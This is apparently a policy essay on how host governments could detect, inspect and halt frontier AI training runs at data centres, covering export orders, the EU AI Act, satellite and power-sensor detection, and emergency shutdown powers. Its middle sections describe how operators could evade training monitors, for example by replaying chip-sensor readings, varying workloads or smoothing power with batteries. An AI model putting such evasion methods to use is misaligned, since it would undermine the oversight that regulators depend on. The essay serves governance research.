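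Two weeks later, Commerce let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through each part of the legal basis. Export rules let BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses and a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. To cover foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology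 to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

The weak point is whether using a model counts as a release of its technology. A customer who types a question gets an answer but never receives the weights. According to the essay, BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a "deemed export" does not include the compiled version of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone copies some of a model's ability by training a new model on a large number of its answers.

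The essay describes the order's legal basis as uncertain, while *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds it plausible. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce ended it. The order had moved quickly through the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

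The order named a developer and two of its models, and the restriction depended on users' nationality, not on the location of the data centres that had trained the models or were running them. The US government had power over Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company, with its management, most of its staff and its technology within reach of American law.

Training abroad might have made the order harder to defend. American export rules cover items that are in the United States or of American origin, and a lawyer could argue that weights computed in Abu Dhabi are neither. A Biden administration rule would have listed model weights as a controlled item, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Still, a company run from San Francisco would have strong reasons to comply with such a letter before disputing it.

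### The triggers side by side

| Law or practice | What triggers it | When it applies | Does the place of training count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Mainly from release, though notice may fall due during training | No |
| California SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | From the start of the run, with a fuller report at release | No |
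| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model in New York | Before the company does any of these in the state | Yes, but deployment there is enough |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users; safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Mainly once the model reaches Korea | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The developer's agreement | Up to 30 days before release | No |
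| US export-control order, 12–30 June 2026 | A letter to an American developer | After release | Not directly |

### The gap before release

Laws tied to the market apply late, because by the time a developer sells a model, the weights already exist and the developer's staff may have been using them for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones.

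A developer might also use its most capable model only for its own research and never sell it. Such a model can be riskier than a public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or let them launch training runs.

The best argument for territorial authority is that the data centre may be the only thing a foreign government can regulate during the months of training, and for as long as the company keeps the model to itself, if that government's law applies only once a model reaches its market. A developer's home state, by contrast, can regulate the company itself at any stage. California already does so on paper, and its law explicitly covers internal use.

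California's SB 53 also shows how little a regulator may learn from a company. The law requires a review before a developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company but, as Kwon and Casper point out, does not define the word. The state receives summaries instead of test results and has no independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper also note that regulators often need to know which companies have powerful internal models before they can demand the information that would tell them. A host government has a small advantage because it at least knows which large data centres are on its soil and who runs them.

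It is an open question whether the EU Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that it can. In the main argument, an internal model needs tools and permissions to be useful, so the developer builds it into a larger AI system. When the developer starts using that system for its own purposes in the Union, it has put the system into service. The preamble then treats the model as if the developer had placed it on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models begin.

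There are good objections. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes systems that exist only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think building the next commercial model should not count as scientific research, which seems right, but no court has settled the point. Even if the Act does apply, European regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The detailed reports that developers promise under the EU's code of practice are due when they place a model on the market.

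On Pistillo's reading, too, the Act's reach depends on whether people in the Union use the system or its output, not on where the model was trained. The Act could apply if an American developer's employees in Dublin use an internal coding assistant trained in Texas. The EU's claim is much weaker over a model trained in Finland that only the developer's staff in California use. Under the current Act, a developer's office in Europe could therefore give the EU more authority over a model than a large training site there would.

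### What a large market can demand

A government with a large market may not need the data centre on its territory to oversee a training run. The European Commission can demand documents about how a company trained a model, whether that happened in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and can fine the company on its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The Commission may learn more from these documents than from a visit to the site, because the developer knows what it trained, on what data and how the model did in tests. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk already apply to developers outside Europe once they place a model on the European market.

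The EU has had one real trial of this, with mixed results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test it, but Anthropic had not released the model to the public and the Commission could not yet compel access. A Commission spokesman said in May that it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic offered access in June (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*), and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September.

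The Next Web contrasts those five months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Commission has not said whether its new powers persuaded Anthropic. The timing is consistent with that, but members of the European Parliament were also applying pressure, and Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers took effect. It is also unclear which version of Mythos the agency received.

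Europe was able to examine a model that Anthropic had never made generally available, and this didn't involve a data centre. But the examination came five months after the announcement and even longer after training, when the only remaining questions were about use and security. Access at that stage comes too late to stop a dangerous model from being created, though it can still limit who uses it.

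Threatening to close its market gives a government leverage only if the developer would be very reluctant to lose that market. The EU has about 450 million people and the United Arab Emirates about 11 million. If the Emirates threatened to ban a model unless its developer handed over training records, the developer could give up that market far more easily than a site full of expensive equipment. Having the data centre on its territory therefore matters most to a government with a small market, especially when the model is for use inside a company whose staff are elsewhere.

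No national government appears to have written a law for that case. A host government could combine two existing rules, New York's filing before development and the EU's compute threshold, by requiring a company to give notice before it starts a run above a certain size. The developer knows the planned size when it reserves the chips, so the notice would cause almost no delay. But the government would be relying on the company to report honestly unless it could check the claim at the site.

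## What a host government could learn by inspecting a site

A host government that requires companies to report large training runs also needs a way to check the reports. What it can learn depends on how much access it has to the site. Satellite images and power records show whether a site is big enough for a frontier run. Counting chips shows only that a run is possible. The operator's records can show who used the chips and for how long, and sensors on the power supply may be able to show whether the work was training. To judge whether the resulting model is dangerous, someone has to test it with help from the company that built it.

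### From outside the fence

AI chips give off so much heat that most data centres keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn the photographs into an estimate of computing capacity. Analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and estimate from manufacturers' specifications how much heat each can remove. This gives the site's IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws:

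IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The true capacity could in theory be twice or half the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

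Analysts make larger errors when they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The next step is to convert power into chips. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with Nvidia's 1,400-watt GB300 chips:

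100,000,000 ÷ (1,400 × 1.74) ≈ 41,000 chips

The 1.74 is Epoch AI's allowance for the other equipment each chip needs, taken from the slightly older GB200. At the speed and utilisation assumed above for the Gulf chip sales, 41,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 28 days. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the time between 20 and 40 days. The estimate is therefore accurate enough to establish whether a site could carry out a run large enough to regulate.

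It is much harder to tell from outside who is using the site, because developers rent capacity under contracts that are often secret. Even basic information can be out of date or missing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Stargate UAE was a year old and showed two partly built buildings. Epoch AI did not know the type of cooling, and it based its projection of 200 MW by December partly on progress at another data centre, in Ajman.

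The Emirati government should have better information in its own files. A host issues the building permits, can ask the utility for power readings, and can see from customs declarations how many chips have entered the country. If a company imports 35,000 chips but its declared site draws enough power for only 20,000, officials have a reason to ask where the rest are. Matching records would not rule out undeclared chips, because smuggled chips don't appear in customs declarations.

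Small sites are the main gap in detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become unworkable as the computation needed for a violation falls. It puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a site would need nearly ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP but only about a month to perform 10^25, the EU threshold. Other records fill only part of the gap. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them.

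### Inside the building

Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with import records. They can also examine the network. Very fast links between tens of thousands of chips suggest that the site was designed for large training runs, though the operator may be using it for inference.

The operator's logs add time. They show which customer reserved which chips and for how long, from which an inspector can calculate an upper limit on the computation. Suppose a customer reserved 10,000 GB300 chips for 30 days. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, in which each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second:

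10,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 2.6 million seconds = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. Without records of how busy the chips were, an inspector couldn't rule out a run above 10^26. The calculation also doesn't show whether the customer was training a model, and if a customer split a run between several operators, each would see only part of it.

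### Operators as record-keepers

A government could have the operator collect this information instead of sending inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. It compares them to airlines and banks, which already check their customers' identities and keep records for governments. It suggests four roles for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules.

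The proposal is practical because operators already collect much of the data, including billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is used. Heim and colleagues argue that these records are probably enough to work out whether a job is large-scale training and how much computation it has consumed. But an operator would need the customer's code and data to check what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

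President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The proposal's main weakness is that the operator may not be independent of the developer. Some developers run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with operators. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply in these cases too, but xAI's records of its own training in Memphis would still be self-reporting. The proposal suits a site like Stargate UAE better, since the company using the chips probably doesn't own them. Even there, the operator would be informing on a customer worth billions of dollars, so the host would need some way to catch false records.

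Researchers who study agreements between rival states assume that the records may be false. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check both that declared work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether at a known site or a hidden one. Their report describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

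Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the technical methods until much more research has been done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. A host government is well placed to use both, since site staff live under its laws and it could protect those who report an undeclared run. But the technicians who maintain racks may know little about the model, and the engineers who know more may work in California.

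Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but argue that data centre inspections can often replace them. This favours the host government because it can station people at the site, while a foreign government has to ask permission.

### Telling training from other work

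During training, the chips compute at high power, then draw about 30 per cent less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no regular cycle because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so monthly billing data would be useless. Software searches five minutes of readings for a repeating cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique borrowed from sonar. In simulations, the software found at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The paper relied on simulations because real measurements from large facilities are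 proprietary.

A sensor closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. A classifier trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

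Rahman and Tajdari (2026) showed in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the chip's own sensors can also supply the data. This needs no extra equipment, but the operator's software reads the sensors, so the operator could replay old readings while training in secret.

Classifiers like these may miss forms of cheating that their designers didn't anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current drawn by a single H200 doing only permitted work, and built a detector that raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

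The method relies on an initial recording of only permitted work to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work in that recording, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

| Check | Tested on | Main result | Weakest result against cheating |
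|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% of training detected |
| Probe with a trained classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Probe compared with permitted work (Kimpson) | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | None detected if the operator corrupts the recording |
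| Meter for a whole facility (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs over a day |

Disguising a training run usually slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested against the facility meter was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, which would stretch the 33-day Gulf run to about nine weeks. They measured this on a very small model, so the figure may differ for a frontier one. About one in eight runs disguised this way would have escaped their test, however long the meter recorded. An operator could also install batteries to smooth out the power draw, which they did not test.

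An alarm wouldn't prove that a frontier run was under way. The facility meter detects a rhythm, and some kinds of inference may produce a similar one. The meter also can't reliably show how large the run is, which is a serious limitation at a site where small training jobs are allowed. Tests on a single chip or in a simulation can't show how well the sensors would work in a hall with 35,000 chips.

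### Checking a run without seeing it

Power sensors can reveal the type of job, but not whether the developer has accurately declared details such as how much computation and which data the job used. Researchers rely on hashes, short codes calculated from a file, to check these details without the developer handing over the data. Any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash.

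*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data line into and out of a site. It would hash the traffic and give the inspector only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later pick records at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

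The device is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a secret run out unnoticed, though it wouldn't directly prevent the run itself. This would matter to a host worried about an undeclared model leaving its territory. The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, but they leave the harder job, rerunning the recorded work to see whether it matches, to others.

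A related idea is proof of training, in which the chips would save hashes of the weights at intervals during the run and inspectors would later check a sample of these logs against the developer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility review, rates this as "requires R&D". As of the end of 2026, researchers can tell training from inference on one chip without seeing the model, but they have not shown they can confirm a developer's account of a frontier run while protecting the developer's secrets.

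### Judging danger

Even a perfect record of a training run would not show whether the resulting model is safe. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and end up with very different models, because they chose different data or trained the model differently after the main run. Baker and colleagues make a similar point that inspectors might verify that a model complied with a rule, such as a limit on operations or test scores, without knowing whether that limit addresses the risk.

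Evaluators need to use the model to judge how dangerous it is. During a training run, they could test a checkpoint, for example by asking it to plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon. They would also want a version without the usual safeguards, since a later user might find a way around a refusal. They would need the developer to explain what its own tests had found and which tools the model works with.

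A host government can anticipate a training run and ask for a test while training is still under way. ENISA, by contrast, got access to Mythos months after the model was finished. Having the machines on its soil doesn't by itself give the host access to the model, since the weights may be encrypted and the people who understand the model may be on another continent.

### Inspectors need the host's consent

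International inspection schemes often take nuclear safeguards as their model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations on site. The inspectors enter under an agreement that the host state can break, as North Korea did when it expelled them in December 2002.

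States have often refused such access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other tools that work from a distance. Companies can object too, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

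Satellites could monitor missile silos, but they can't tell whether a data centre is training a model or running one. An AI agreement would probably need people or equipment inside the buildings, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Any international scheme therefore has to include the host states. Washington can order an American developer to cooperate, but it can't admit an international inspector to a building in Abu Dhabi without the Emirates' agreement. American inspections of foreign sites, which depend on export licences, also need the host's agreement. The power to admit or refuse inspectors may be the most important thing a small state gains from hosting a site.

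Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from measuring enriched uranium, because enriched uranium has few uses, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. But chips should be easier to track from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the memory those processors need.

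The treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to offer. A similar rule for AI would exempt the leading AI powers from mandatory inspections, including the United States and China, which together have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity.

Those two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about inspections, as far as is publicly known. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. After talks in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had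 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The November agreement builds on a narrower 2024 understanding about keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had previously reached. These commitments all concern how governments use AI or communicate about it, and neither country has agreed to let the other check what it trains. Smaller hosts could still test inspections among themselves, which would cover little of the world's capacity but could show whether the methods work at real sites.

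### Oversight or espionage

A developer may see a host government's safety inspection as a security risk. Brookings lists the powers of host governments among the security risks of building frontier data centres abroad. A host may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and its intelligence services might steal the weights or gain covert access to the system. Brookings is writing about American security, but a developer of any nationality would have the same worry, because an inspector who can copy a checkpoint to test it can also pass it to a rival company.

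Even a modest probe installed to detect training might also help a spy, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, as Gargiulo and Kulp note. Slower sensors should reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings. A meter that takes a few readings a second for the whole building would probably be of little use to a spy.

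The conflict is therefore sharpest over the model itself. A host can learn the number of chips, the customer's name and the approximate size of a run at little risk to the developer. To test what the model can do, evaluators could send it questions through a controlled connection without holding a copy of the weights. This would limit how deeply they could examine the model, but a developer that would refuse to hand over a checkpoint might accept this arrangement.

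The developer would still have to trust the host's intentions. A government that owns a stake in a competing AI company has a motive to look for more than safety problems, and a developer can't easily tell whether a regulator is doing so. A host that wants access for safety would do better to agree limits on that access before construction than to invoke a general disclosure law once the data centre is running.

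### Who could use the access

A host government will learn little from entering a site unless its inspectors know what to look for. Most hosts have customs officers who can count chips and electrical engineers who can read meters. Interpreting an operator's logs requires data-centre specialists, and testing a frontier model requires a team of researchers with their own secure computers. Few governments have such a team.

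Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the EU has ENISA and its small AI Office. Britain, the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia were not. Membership is a rough guide to a government's expertise, since an institute may publish guidelines without being able to test a frontier model, and a country outside the network may have capable specialists in its security services.

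There appears to be no published comparison of what each host government could do with access to a training site. Brookings plans to assess host countries' laws and security capabilities in later papers, but it will focus on how well those countries would protect American assets, not how well they could evaluate a model.

A host without its own evaluators could invite another country's institute to test models trained in its territory. The developer might prefer this, because the host would receive the findings without handling the weights. But the host would depend on foreign experts to judge whether a training run was dangerous, and it would have to decide how to respond if they concluded that it was.

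## How a host government could stop a training run

If evaluators concluded that a training run was dangerous, the host government could physically stop the machines quite easily. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. On 1 March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, interrupting the power and setting off fire-suppression systems whose water did further damage.

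To stop a training run lawfully, a government needs a legal ground and an official with the authority to give the order. The table sets out the main options. The speeds for curtailment and for control of a company come from real cases, and the others are rough estimates.

| Means | Who orders it | Usual legal ground | Speed | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtailment | Grid operator, through the local utility | Shortage of electricity | 30 minutes for some Texas sites | Pauses, unless the site has other power |
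| Disconnection | Utility or energy regulator | Breach of the connection terms | Days to weeks | Pauses, unless the site has other power |
| Permit withdrawal | The authority that issued the permit | Breach of the permit's conditions | Months, with appeals | Continues until the decision takes effect |
| Court order | A judge | Breach of an existing law | Days to months | Pauses if the judge orders a halt |
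| Emergency order | A minister or head of government | Threat to life, security or essential supplies | Hours | Pauses |
| Seizure of the site or control of the company | A minister or a court | Emergency law or company law | Same day | The government can also hold the checkpoints stored there |

### Cutting the power in Texas

Texas has unusually detailed rules for cutting off large electricity customers. They originated with a 2021 winter storm, when at least 246 people died and millions of households lost power while some industrial sites kept theirs, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The state later passed Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025.

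The connection standards in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* apply to sites with a total load above 75 MW that seek new or expanded connections to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator that serves most of Texas. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower this threshold but not raise it. At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 75 MW would power about 37,500 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Most new sites that could host a frontier run are therefore well above the threshold.

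ERCOT's powers depend on how a site gets its electricity:

- Some sites above the threshold have backup generators that can meet at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order these sites to switch to their generators or cut their consumption.
- Some customers connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines. If they joined after 31 December 2025, the utility must have a way to cut them off during controlled blackouts, whatever their size. Certain critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt.
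- Some new data centres above the threshold share a connection with an existing power station. The commission can refuse such an arrangement or attach conditions to it, including cuts in an emergency.

The blackout rule does not cover the 200 MW or more already running at Abilene by December 2025, because that load predates the cut-off date. ERCOT must also set up a service that pays large customers to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice, but joining is voluntary.

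The commission first applied the rule on shared connections to a contested case in July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a 260 MW AI data centre in Armstrong County that the developer Crusoe proposed to build with Google beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. A neighbouring data centre of about the same size already had permission to use the same connection. ERCOT wanted both data centres to shut down within 30 minutes of an emergency order, without compensation, which would remove 525.5 MW of demand.

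The companies objected that this was about twice what the wind farm could supply. They argued that the law let the commission make up only for the power that the wind farm would stop sending to the grid. The commission sided with ERCOT, reasoning that if only one data centre shut down, the other would absorb the wind power and none would reach the grid. ERCOT must give an hour's notice when practicable, and the conditions bind any later owner.

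Crusoe also argued that rapid shutdowns would damage servers and could destroy data. The commission answered that the companies had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. A host government concerned about AI could use the same reasoning, since a developer that has agreed to shutdowns in return for early power has weaker grounds to object to one.

The Texas Public Utility Commission adopted its general connection standards on 18 September 2026. It dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The commission could not have dropped the power to order backup generation or cuts in power use, because that power comes from the statute.

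In July the Texas utility commission also approved "ride-through" rules to stop large data centres from disconnecting during brief disturbances in the grid's voltage or frequency (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). When hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear at once, power stations suddenly produce too much, which can destabilise the grid further. A government closing a gigawatt site would therefore want to reduce its load over several minutes rather than cut its power all at once.

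### A power shortage as the legal ground

ERCOT can use these emergency powers only when electricity is short or it expects a shortage. Suppose Texas officials learned on a mild day in April that a model in training could help someone design a pathogen. The grid would have power to spare, so ERCOT would have no grounds to order a cut in the data centre's power. If it invented a shortage, the data centre's operator could go to court with market data showing otherwise. ERCOT's engineers also have no expertise in judging AI models, and the statute does not require them to do so.

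An order to cut a data centre's power during a real shortage lasts only as long as the shortage. A four-day emergency would delay the 33-day Gulf run described earlier by four days. The site could then draw power again, regardless of the model's capabilities.

An order to use backup generators or cut consumption may not stop a training run, because the site can choose the generators and continue training. The law does not exempt the site from emissions limits, which may restrict how long it can run diesel generators.

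On-site generation weakens curtailment further. The Armstrong County development includes 933 MW of gas turbines, under construction, that will not connect to the grid. Ordering the site off the grid would not by itself stop chips that run on those turbines. Frequent curtailment also gives developers more reason to avoid it. White & Case suggest that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build long-lasting storage or sites that are entirely off the grid.

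A host government could still close a gas pipeline or order a turbine operator to stop. Where the state owns the energy companies, as in much of the Gulf, officials could probably do this with a telephone call. Elsewhere they would need a separate legal ground, and they would still have to deal with what happens once the power returns.

### What survives a power cut

Developers store checkpoints on drives that keep their contents without electricity. With 30 minutes' notice, a developer could probably save a new checkpoint and lose no work. If the power failed without warning, a developer that saved a checkpoint every hour would lose at most one of the 792 hours in the 33-day run, or about 0.1 per cent. When the power returns, engineers check the equipment, load the last checkpoint and continue the run.

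A power cut therefore pauses a run without undoing it. If the cut came on day 30, the developer would still have a model that had completed about 91 per cent of its planned training. That model might already have most of the abilities that worried the evaluators, and the developer could use it on far fewer chips than training requires. If a copy exists at another site with enough chips, training could resume there.

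To undo the run, a government would have to find and delete every copy of the weights. Police could remove the drives from the building, but they could not reach a copy stored in California, and encryption might stop them from confirming what they had seized. A pause could still be valuable because it would give evaluators time to test the latest checkpoint, if the developer cooperated, and give the host time to contact the developer's home government.

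### Permits, courts and emergency orders

Withdrawing a permit is much slower than cutting power. The authority that issued it usually has to show a breach of the permit's conditions, hear the company's side and wait for appeals. The lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines gives an idea of the pace. It took about six months for the judge to decide that the case could go ahead, and the Gulf run would have finished months before then.

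Refusing a site its first grid connection is easier than disconnecting it later. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid. The queue totals an estimated 474,000 MW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose their chance of a connection (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A government could use such an audit to ask about planned training runs, though Texas has not done so. The threat of refusal works only on sites that are still waiting.

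Within days, a judge can grant a temporary injunction, an order that preserves the situation until trial. To get one, the government would have to identify a law the developer was probably breaking. Few host countries have any law on training, so an emergency power may be the only quick option for a government that believes lives are at risk.

In 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The campaign group ControlAI published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Supporters intended the power for an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

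The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports another objection, that a British shutdown would do nothing about systems that companies create in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, but a weaker one against having it, because a dangerous run could take place in Britain and the power would impose little burden until a minister used it.

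In October the government proposed a different clause for the same bill. According to a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies are. Britain sought this power over companies worldwide within two months of turning down a power over buildings on its own soil.

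### Taking control of the company: Nexperia

A government that controls the operator can cut the power, but it can also order staff to stop a run, keep the checkpoints and give evaluators access. The nearest recent example involves Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia has its headquarters in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company.

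On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a move the government announced in October. It was the Act's first use since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). Officials alleged that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had tried to transfer assets and technology to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It therefore gave the state control over the company's management but not ownership.

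The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, intervened separately. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with a trustee, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court acted under company law on its own assessment of how Nexperia was run. Wingtech could ask for judicial review of the minister's order, but Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that a request would not suspend the order.

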